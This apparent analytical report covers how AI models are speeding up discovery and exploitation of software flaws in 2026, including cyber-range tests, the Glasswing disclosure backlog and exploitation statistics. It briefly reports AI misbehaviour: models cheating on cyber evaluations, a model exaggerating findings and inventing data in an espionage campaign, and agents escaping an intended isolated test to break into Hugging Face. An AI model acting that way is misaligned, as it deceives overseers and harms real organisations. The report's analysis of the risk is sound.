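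Schneier goes further than Epoch AI in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and flatly denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic won't release the details needed to check its claims. One of Anthropic's experiments makes his denial hard to accept in full. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. In the two mildest categories, Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused 250 to 275 crashes, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of the program in ten cases, which the older models never did.

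Each model had the same number of runs, so extra runs can't explain the difference. However, a run may cost more with the newer model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The results suggest that Mythos Preview is perhaps twice as good as the older model at finding flaws and has improved far more at exploiting them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws are serious, though the maintainers' ratings give some reason to doubt that judgement.

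### A simulated attack on a company

An intruder has to do much more than find a flaw in source code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test models on the other parts of an attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 machines in four zones, and the model starts without login details. The designers built in a 32-step attack route, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

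Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 runs, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on simulated industrial equipment that no model had finished before.

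Ten runs are so few that chance could explain part of the rise from three successes to six. A small improvement at each step can also greatly raise the success rate of a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the attack 30% of the time would pass each step 96.3% of the time. Raising that to 98.4% would double its success rate to 60%.

AISI's networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Even an independent 5% risk of eviction at each of the 32 steps would cut its success rate from 60% to about 12%.

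The models also did better when they could use more tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Drew Breunig, quoted in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), reads too much into this result when he concludes that, if the trend continues, defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers spend using them. AISI measured attacks on a network with planted weaknesses, and searching real code may stop producing gains sooner.

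### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tests models on a larger set of shorter hacking tasks and uses the results to calculate a time horizon. This is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, an 8-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and a 4.7-month one by about 5.9.

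Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, but the tasks had become too easy to measure by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even so, leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A passed test can also mislead because models sometimes cheat, which AISI reported in July that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

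### Newer models and a harder network

Later tests have used more realistic targets. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's models on 226 challenges that used real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category.

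AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger protections. Separate systems control its corporate, management and research accounts, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on the computers looks for attacks. AISI did not plant a route through the network for attackers to find. On 1 December 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments to test their guesses about the protected services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

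These results suggest that AI systems can break into more than just badly protected networks. Still, AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI nevertheless calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

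Zero Energy had no security team or anyone else to respond to alerts, so, as Haigh points out, the results don't show that a model could evade a capable team. They also don't show that a team would have caught it. The limited evidence on stealth suggests that it is improving more slowly than the ability to find and exploit flaws. In Irregular's shorter exercises, success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, while success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

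The tests also cover only some of the kinds of equipment an attacker might face. Zero Energy simulated a company with all its systems on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. Cooling Tower is closer to a factory or power station, but it is only one simulation. Mythos Preview's failure there in April revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Attackers may also struggle to get real industrial equipment to practise on. Guessing and testing works best on a copy that they can crash as often as they like. Without one, they have to test on the victim's equipment, where each failure might alert someone.

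## From a reported flaw to an installed patch

Several groups of people, most of them working for different organisations, have to act before a patch for a reported flaw is installed. So far, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the work that follows.

### Who does each step

Suppose an AI search finds a flaw in a small open-source library that the dental booking program uses to shrink patients' photographs. The library is maintained by three volunteers who have never heard of the booking company.

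When one of Anthropic's models reports a flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces it to confirm that it is real, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The reviewers also rate the flaw's severity, which affects how soon anybody works on it. Mythos Preview often rates flaws too high, partly because severity depends on how people run a program, which is hard to tell from its source code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a flaw in Temporal Server that Mythos Preview rated critical. The maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it.

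The report then goes privately to the three volunteers. Maintainers tend to answer quickly. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes an analysis by the security vendor Tuskira, in which maintainers took a median of about five hours to acknowledge a report from Anthropic.

Writing the patch takes longer. Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then, however, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. An average can include only finished patches, so this one probably left out the slowest cases.

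Next the volunteers test the patch and release a new version of the library. Before the dentists are protected, the booking company has to put that version into its own program, then test and release the updated program, and each of the 3,000 practices has to install it. A popular library reaches its users by many such routes. By Tuskira's count, a single flaw in the image-processing library ImageMagick can spread to 18 or more packaged versions.

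### Twenty-five arriving, one and a half leaving

The best public figures on these queues come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 so that it and about 50 partners could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. That averages roughly 25 reports and 1.5 known patches a day over about nine weeks.

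Tuskira describes all 1,596 findings as verified, which is probably wrong. By then, Anthropic had sent out 1,129 findings without checking them, because the maintainers had asked for everything it had.

The daily rates also don't prove that the situation is as hopeless as they make it look. If maintainers received 25 reports a day and fixed every flaw exactly 60 days after hearing about it, they would have fixed only about 75 by the end of the ninth week. But by then they would be fixing flaws as fast as new ones were reported, with a steady 1,500 waiting. The spring figures fit this scenario about as well as they fit a backlog that grows forever.

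By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Since May, maintainers had received about 21 reports a day and released about 3.2 known patches a day. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from the May batch, about 60% of that batch would have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share may be lower, because some reports were duplicates and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but maintainers were clearly more than 60 days behind.

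Findings also wait before they are reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. In May, some maintainers also asked it to slow down.

### 217 fixes or 629

A week after the November update, Garrity published VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's count of 629 patches for 5,087 reported findings gives a rate of 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave that count on 30 November, but the count comes from the 2 November update that Garrity also used.

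| What Anthropic counted on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates, meaning everything the models flagged before any check | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings those firms had confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Reported findings that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
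| Reported findings with a released patch | 629 |
| Entries marked "fixed" in the public ledger | 217 |

The 0.6% and 12% rates differ mostly because they have different denominators. Garrity's 0.6% counts all the candidates, including the about 87% that Anthropic had not reported to maintainers, so it reflects the whole process, including Anthropic's own queue for checking. The 12% counts only reported findings, so it is the better measure of how maintainers are coping. It may be somewhat too low, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings had no outside review and some of those won't need a patch.

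The two sides also count fixes differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Garrity's 217 are the part of the 629 that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. The ledger may lag behind, since Anthropic keeps an entry's details secret until its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch. Garrity claims that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November. But Anthropic's dashboard, its summary page for the project, had shown 421 patches in Garrity's own September analysis, so by that count they fixed 208 in that period.

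Garrity also points to the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic uses the label for a finding that repeats another of its own, but Garrity takes it as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. In September he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which better supports his worry about delay.

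Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products. But Garrity is right about the main problem, because Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates in two months and, on either count, maintainers patched only a small fraction of that number.

### Why curl rejected most of its reports

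Garrity also cites the maintainers of curl, who had received 34 reports from Anthropic. They had decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess the other nine.

These reports came from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. OSS Scanner skips human review and sends findings straight to projects that sign up, so their maintainers have to check them. Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

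The curl project signed up and received 45 reports in one email on 5 November. Stenberg, its lead developer, gives the final verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three described no bug, and one was completely wrong.

So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. That helps explain how outside firms can confirm 94.2% of Anthropic's findings while a maintainer rejects most of them, since the firms also count real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Stenberg complains that AI models often combine curl's options in bizarre ways that no real application would. The project has also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The scanner itself had rated only one of the 45 flaws above low severity, as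 medium.

The scanner does better on serious flaws. Professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anthropic says 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anthropic also used the scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks such an attack would rarely succeed.

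Maintainers need time to handle even good reports. When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the problems from the November email were still unfixed, and he describes all the key maintainers as overloaded. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. The Atlantic Council argues that a strategy of finding and disclosing flaws is likely to fail if it ignores whether projects can respond, and curl's experience supports that.

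A slower approach may get a larger share of reported flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI search that double-checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But those are his own figures, and 120 reports across 15 projects put far less pressure on maintainers than thousands do.

Maintainers disagree about how long the flood of reports will last. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, thinks it has peaked, whereas Stenberg expects no decrease for several months. Each may be right about his own project. But the backlog can keep growing even after new reports peak. At the rates since May, Anthropic's reports alone would have to fall by about 85% before patches kept pace with them.

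### Thirty days instead of ninety

Anthropic will nevertheless give maintainers less time to fix flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and all others after 45, compared with the current limit of 90 days for both. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

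Some reports of serious flaws have passed the 90-day limit, but Anthropic has not published them. It is giving the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

Anthropic's main reason for a shorter deadline is that rediscovery is becoming more common. Suppose somebody else has a 10% chance each month of finding a given flaw. The chance that they find it is then 10% over 30 days and 27% over 90 days. But if Anthropic publishes the flaw after 30 days and no patch exists, every attacker can learn of it. The shorter deadline therefore helps only if it makes patches arrive sooner, and overworked volunteers may not be able to work faster.

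The policy partly allows for this. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic will usually accept the maintainer's severity rating, so a project that rates a flaw medium gets 45 days. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner are exempt from the new deadlines.

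### Patches that AI systems write

Anthropic's other reason is that models now help to write the fixes. The US defence research agency DARPA tested how far this could go in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source code and to patch them without human help. Together, the finalists' systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, about four in five of those they found.

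The organisers knew which flaws they had planted, which made patches easier to judge. A maintainer has the harder task of deciding whether a change is safe for every program that uses the code. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, a system for repairing flaws. It had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects over the previous six months and, as a precaution, researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it.

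Many of the OSS Scanner reports to curl included a suggested patch. Stenberg says some were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The report that was completely wrong flagged safe code in curl as a flaw, and applying its suggested patch unchecked would have introduced the very vulnerability it described.

Companies have made faster progress on their own software. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and can propose fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with 1.5 a day for open-source maintainers in spring. Nobody has adjusted this comparison for the severity of the flaws or the number of people working on them, so most of the difference may have nothing to do with the tool. Anthropic attributes it largely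 to companies fixing code they own.

### Makers that ship their own updates

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can confirm it, write the patch and test it with staff who know the code, without having to persuade an outsider to read a report. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for version 148. A Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, 401 of which Google had found itself. Browsers usually install their own updates, so these fixes can reach most users within days.

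Microsoft released roughly 1,100 fixes in November. Such a large total shows that a company can repair flaws in bulk, but not how many flaws remain or how many of the repaired ones an attacker could have used. Microsoft can install patches automatically on many home computers, but a hospital or bank often tests them on its own systems first.

Testing takes time because a patch that fixes a flaw can still break something else. A stricter check on input, for instance, may reject data that a customer's program has always sent. Tuskira, a vendor, says that testing an update to an ordinary software package commonly takes two to six weeks. It estimates that three to five months pass between a private report to a maintainer and an installed fix at a large organisation. This estimate is rough and based on the steps involved, not on measured times for real patches, and Tuskira is promoting its own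 method for deciding which patches are urgent.

Skipping the tests shortens the delay, but an untested patch may break something important. If each of 1,100 patches had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, an organisation that installed them all untested would have about a 67% chance of at least one serious failure. Most organisations need only some of Microsoft's patches, so their risk would be lower. Jeremie Harris, the chief executive of Gladstone AI, also warned in late November that rapid fixes can cause disruption, EconoTimes reports.

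Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan and others suffered outages in the middle of that month. The timing alone doesn't show that hurried patches were the cause, since large systems also fail because of configuration mistakes, expired certificates and broken equipment. To blame a patch, investigators would need to identify the update and show how it led to the failure. In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike traced the crash of about 8.5 million Windows machines to a faulty update of its own. Without similar evidence, the November outages aren't a good argument for patching more slowly.

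An organisation can reduce both risks by rushing only the most important patches. Tuskira gives the example of a company with 1,200 copies of the web server nginx and a critical flaw to fix. The company checks which copies include the faulty component, have it switched on in a vulnerable configuration and accept connections from the internet. Only three of those have neither a login requirement nor a protective filter in front of them. The company patches those three immediately and tests the update properly before installing it on the rest. This works only if an organisation knows what it is running, and the dental practice with the forgotten server in a cupboard does not.

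## What attackers have exploited so far

Attackers never use most of the flaws that people discover, so a growing backlog of repairs is a weak guide to the number of attacks. Several organisations count the flaws that attackers have actually used. Their totals rose in 2026, though much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, when VulnCheck's afternoon count was 100,222, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A separate tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In June, an international association of security teams still expected about 66,000 for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

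VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI searches, but some of it comes from changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded. Help Net Security notes that GitHub and VulnCheck had expanded their cataloguing and added old records. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these counts, points out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

Attackers used very few of the software flaws disclosed in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18. But they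 saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

VulnCheck's catalogue is much larger, partly because it gathers reports from dozens of outside sources. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. By 13 November 2026, the company had added 1,363 for 2026, or about 1.4% of that year's CVEs. This share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), although Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes it as stable.

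VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November, already 54% more than in all of 2025. The number can rise even as the share of flaws that are exploited falls, because the total has doubled.

The percentage also mixes two groups, because many of the flaws that attackers start using in a given year were published in earlier years. CyberScoop reports that by the end of 2025 attackers had used only 422 of the flaws published that year, or about 1%. Either figure means that someone deciding which patches to install first can leave the great majority until later.

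### Why July's reports found no rise

In July, several news outlets reported that the feared wave of attacks hadn't arrived. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) found no increase in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reported, using VulnCheck's figures, that newly exploited flaws rose 10% in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, while CVEs rose 45%.

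Those reports described the first half of the year fairly, but the number of exploited flaws depends heavily on the catalogue used. *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from the security company Flashpoint, counts 239 for those six months and only 82 in CISA's list. VulnCheck counts 495. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), Garrity reports that VulnCheck's decoy servers had recorded attacks using 61 of those 495, and that CISA had listed only 12 of the 61.

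| Catalogue | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Latest count for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | 127 | – | 141 by the end of August |
| VulnCheck | 884 | 495 | 1,363 by 13 November |
| Flashpoint | – | 239 | – |
| CISA | – | 82 | about 200 by November, counting only flaws numbered in 2026 |

The later counts suggest that exploitation sped up after June. Going by the November figure from the journalist Brian Krebs, whom Hackaday cites, CISA added at least 118 flaws in under five months, compared with 82 in the previous six. VulnCheck's additions rose from about 83 a month to nearly 200.

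Part of VulnCheck's jump may come from how it adds entries. Zero Day Clock, which combines that catalogue with CISA's and several others, shows only 674 new listings by the end of August. That would mean about half of VulnCheck's entries for the year arrived in the following ten weeks, which could reflect a surge of attacks or a large batch of older cases that VulnCheck added late.

Reporting delays make it hard to tell from any catalogue when attacks began. Oracle patched a serious flaw in its WebLogic software in January, and attackers were using it the same month. SC Media's *CISA adds Oracle WebLogic bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue only on 24 August. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the counts for 2026 will keep growing after the year ends.

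### How a patch helps attackers

N-days appear to account for most of the increase in Google's figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the monthly totals leaves about 3 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026.

The rise in zero-days is small but not negligible. At 11 a month, the year would end with about 130, well above the record of 100 that Google reported for 2023, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. August had 22, which may be one bad month or the start of a trend.

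Attackers can learn from a patch because it changes the faulty code. Suppose the old version of the dental company's program checked only the name of an uploaded file, and the patch adds a line that checks its contents. An attacker who compares the two versions sees the new line and can guess what the old program would accept, without searching the whole program for a flaw. He can test his exploit on a copy of the old version and then look for dental practices that still run it.

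AI systems are well suited to this work because the comparison narrows the search and the result is easy to check. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Google's analysts as saying only that it is "possible" that such tools explain the growth in n-days. More direct evidence came in November. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant had found at least one operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks without a human.

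Attackers can quickly exploit a flaw that defenders found with AI and disclosed. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which lets technicians control distant machines. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. But attackers don't seem to exploit flaws found by AI more often than other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws.

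Attackers sometimes wait until someone explains a flaw in more detail than the patch does. The makers of Plex, a program for streaming films from a home computer, fixed a set of flaws in early August. The first known attacks came in October, about a day after someone published a detailed explanation of the flaws. Anyone who had installed the update in those two months was safe from these attacks.

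### From 72 hours to 24

Attackers took 72 hours on average to exploit a flaw in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026, according to a widely repeated estimate of how long owners have to install a patch before attacks begin. The estimate comes from Alexander Leslie, an adviser at the security company Recorded Future. Business Standard reports his remark without explaining which flaws he included or when he started counting the hours.

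Leslie's average is too low to cover all exploited flaws if VulnCheck's data are even roughly right. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If half of the flaws took at least 80 days, the average would be at least 40 days even if attackers had exploited the rest on the day of publication. Leslie may have meant only flaws that attackers exploit quickly, or the time they need to write an exploit once they start.

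VulnCheck's median is also an imperfect measure of how fast attackers work. A flaw published in May can appear in June's data only if attackers used it quickly, so a surge in new flaws can pull the median down even when attackers work no faster. Other figures in the same analysis show little change in the first weeks after publication. About 200 flaws reached the catalogue within 31 days of publication, much as in earlier periods, and the share that attackers used on or before publication day fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

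However, the data end in June, and Clubic reports that VulnCheck has measured shorter delays since the summer. The fastest attacks leave no time to test a patch. VulnCheck published flaws in a refrigeration controller, and one of its decoys recorded an attempt to exploit them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's database.

### Attacks in which AI took part

Investigators usually can't tell from a break-in whether an AI system helped. The best evidence comes from companies that can see how attackers use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The model sometimes exaggerated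 its findings or invented data, so the attackers had to check its output.

In May 2026, Google's analysts described a zero-day exploit that they believe attackers developed with AI. In November, decoy servers recorded a group exploiting a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH. Hackaday reports that the group installed a backdoor that AI appears to have written. AI may have helped only after the group had broken in.

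In July, in one of the year's clearest cases, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for the test. According to Business Standard, the intrusion took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. Unlike AISI's simulated company, Hugging Face was a real organisation with its own defences.

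Together, these cases leave little doubt that AI systems can take part in real intrusions. But they can't show how much of the rise in exploited flaws AI has caused, because nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks or of the attacks that would have happened without AI.

### Victims of the PHP and Java flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The pair was nicknamed PHP2Shell. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit them four days earlier, before the flaws were public.

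Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) describes a campaign that took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux to gain full control. Researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

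Confirmed break-ins were rare compared with attempts, and the cloud security company Wiz had seen no complete PHP2Shell attack succeed in its own data. The exploit depends on how each server arranges its memory, so one that works on one server usually fails on another. AI may make the exploit easier to adapt. In Hacktron's tests, the most capable models adapted it to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried failed. Hacktron sells AI security research, so it has an interest in that result.

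A catalogue entry doesn't always mean there is a known victim. CISA listed another October flaw, in the data-compression tool Brotli, as exploited. One security firm had recorded an attack that used the flaw, but when the firm replayed the attack in its laboratory, the final step failed in all 50 attempts.

The Java flaw, Java4Shell, had no confirmed victims by the end of November. According to Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* (2026), the security company Calif found it on 24 October with OpenAI's Codex in about an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, for less than $200. A user had reported the bug publicly in June, and another developer had proposed a fix in September that was never adopted, so attackers could have learned of the flaw months before the official patch on 17 November.

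The Java4Shell flaw is harder to exploit than to find. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) explains that the faulty code runs only on certain recent processors. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but to take control, an attacker also needs a way to learn where the program keeps its data in memory and a separate exploit for each application. On 19 November, Kovacs (2026) reported attempts but no confirmed success in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) reported that there was still no mass exploitation on 30 November.

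### Who is left exposed

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 live websites that had not shown a fixed version of PHP the day after the patch came out. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% of the sites reported a fixed version after two days. On cloud servers that the owners must update themselves, 13% did after two days and 23% after two weeks.

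These shares are minimums because some systems install a fix without changing the version number they report. The number of vulnerable machines Wiz could see fell by 67% in a week, which is more encouraging, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

If AI cut the time to build such an exploit from two weeks to two days, the share of sites still open when it was ready would rise from 77% to 87% on the cloud networks and stay at about 4% on the managed networks. Faster attacks make only a modest difference to the slowest owners, who were already exposed. They matter more to organisations that patch at a middling speed. A hospital that tests every update for three weeks, for example, would patch in time to stop an exploit that took a month to build, but not one that took two days.

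Some old software gets no patch. IPinfo found another 265,141 sites on older versions of PHP, of which 2.8% moved to a fixed version within two weeks. The oldest versions received no fix, and replacing them can mean rewriting parts of the website. In November, attackers also exploited the library Idunno.AntiCsrf, which nobody has updated for many years. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) reports that a patch is unlikely and that Mandiant advises organisations to replace the library. A firm with no programmer would struggle to replace it, or even to discover that its website contains it.

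Attacks on old equipment can have physical consequences. In October, attackers sabotaged the refrigeration of about 700 French supermarkets. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators found Dixell controllers among the compromised equipment. Copeland, which makes them, has issued no patches for one widely used Dixell model since March. Many shop owners disconnected their equipment in response to the sabotage. IPinfo counted 1,324 refrigeration dashboards from another maker, Danfoss, on the French internet before the attacks and 131 a month later.

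Owners can also move quickly without an attack if delay would break something they notice. When Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certain security certificates, 88% of the university web addresses that IPinfo checked still used them. A week later, that had fallen to 9%. An unpatched server keeps working normally until somebody breaks in, so its owner gets no such warning.

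### What the counts miss

Attacks that nobody detects don't appear in any catalogue. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a zero-day in VMware vCenter, software for managing virtual machines, from at least early September, more than two months before the patch. Until somebody discovered the attacks, the flaw would not have counted as known or exploited.

The catalogues also omit much of what happens after a flaw lets an attacker in. On VulnCheck's decoys, requests to steal passwords and other access keys rose from about 1% of all exploitation in January to between 25% and 35% in September and October, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). An attacker who later logs in with a stolen key doesn't need to exploit another flaw, so the intrusion doesn't increase the count.

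A count of flaws doesn't measure the number of victims or their losses. A single vulnerability in Optimizely, a service for testing changes to websites, let an attacker plant malicious code that reached 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. In November, the Japanese institute RIKEN shut down its Fugaku supercomputer after intruders took over several internal servers. They may have copied details of up to 4,222 users, and RIKEN has to rebuild the servers before work can resume. A catalogue would list the flaw they used as one entry, just as it would a flaw that let someone mine cryptocurrency on a home media server.

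## Protections that work against unknown flaws

A hospital could have installed every patch on the day it appeared and still been vulnerable to the VMware vCenter attacks, which began more than two months before there was a patch. Some protections don't depend on anyone knowing about the flaw. They rule out a kind of mistake, limit what an intruder can reach, or help the owner notice the intrusion and recover.

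### Languages that prevent memory errors

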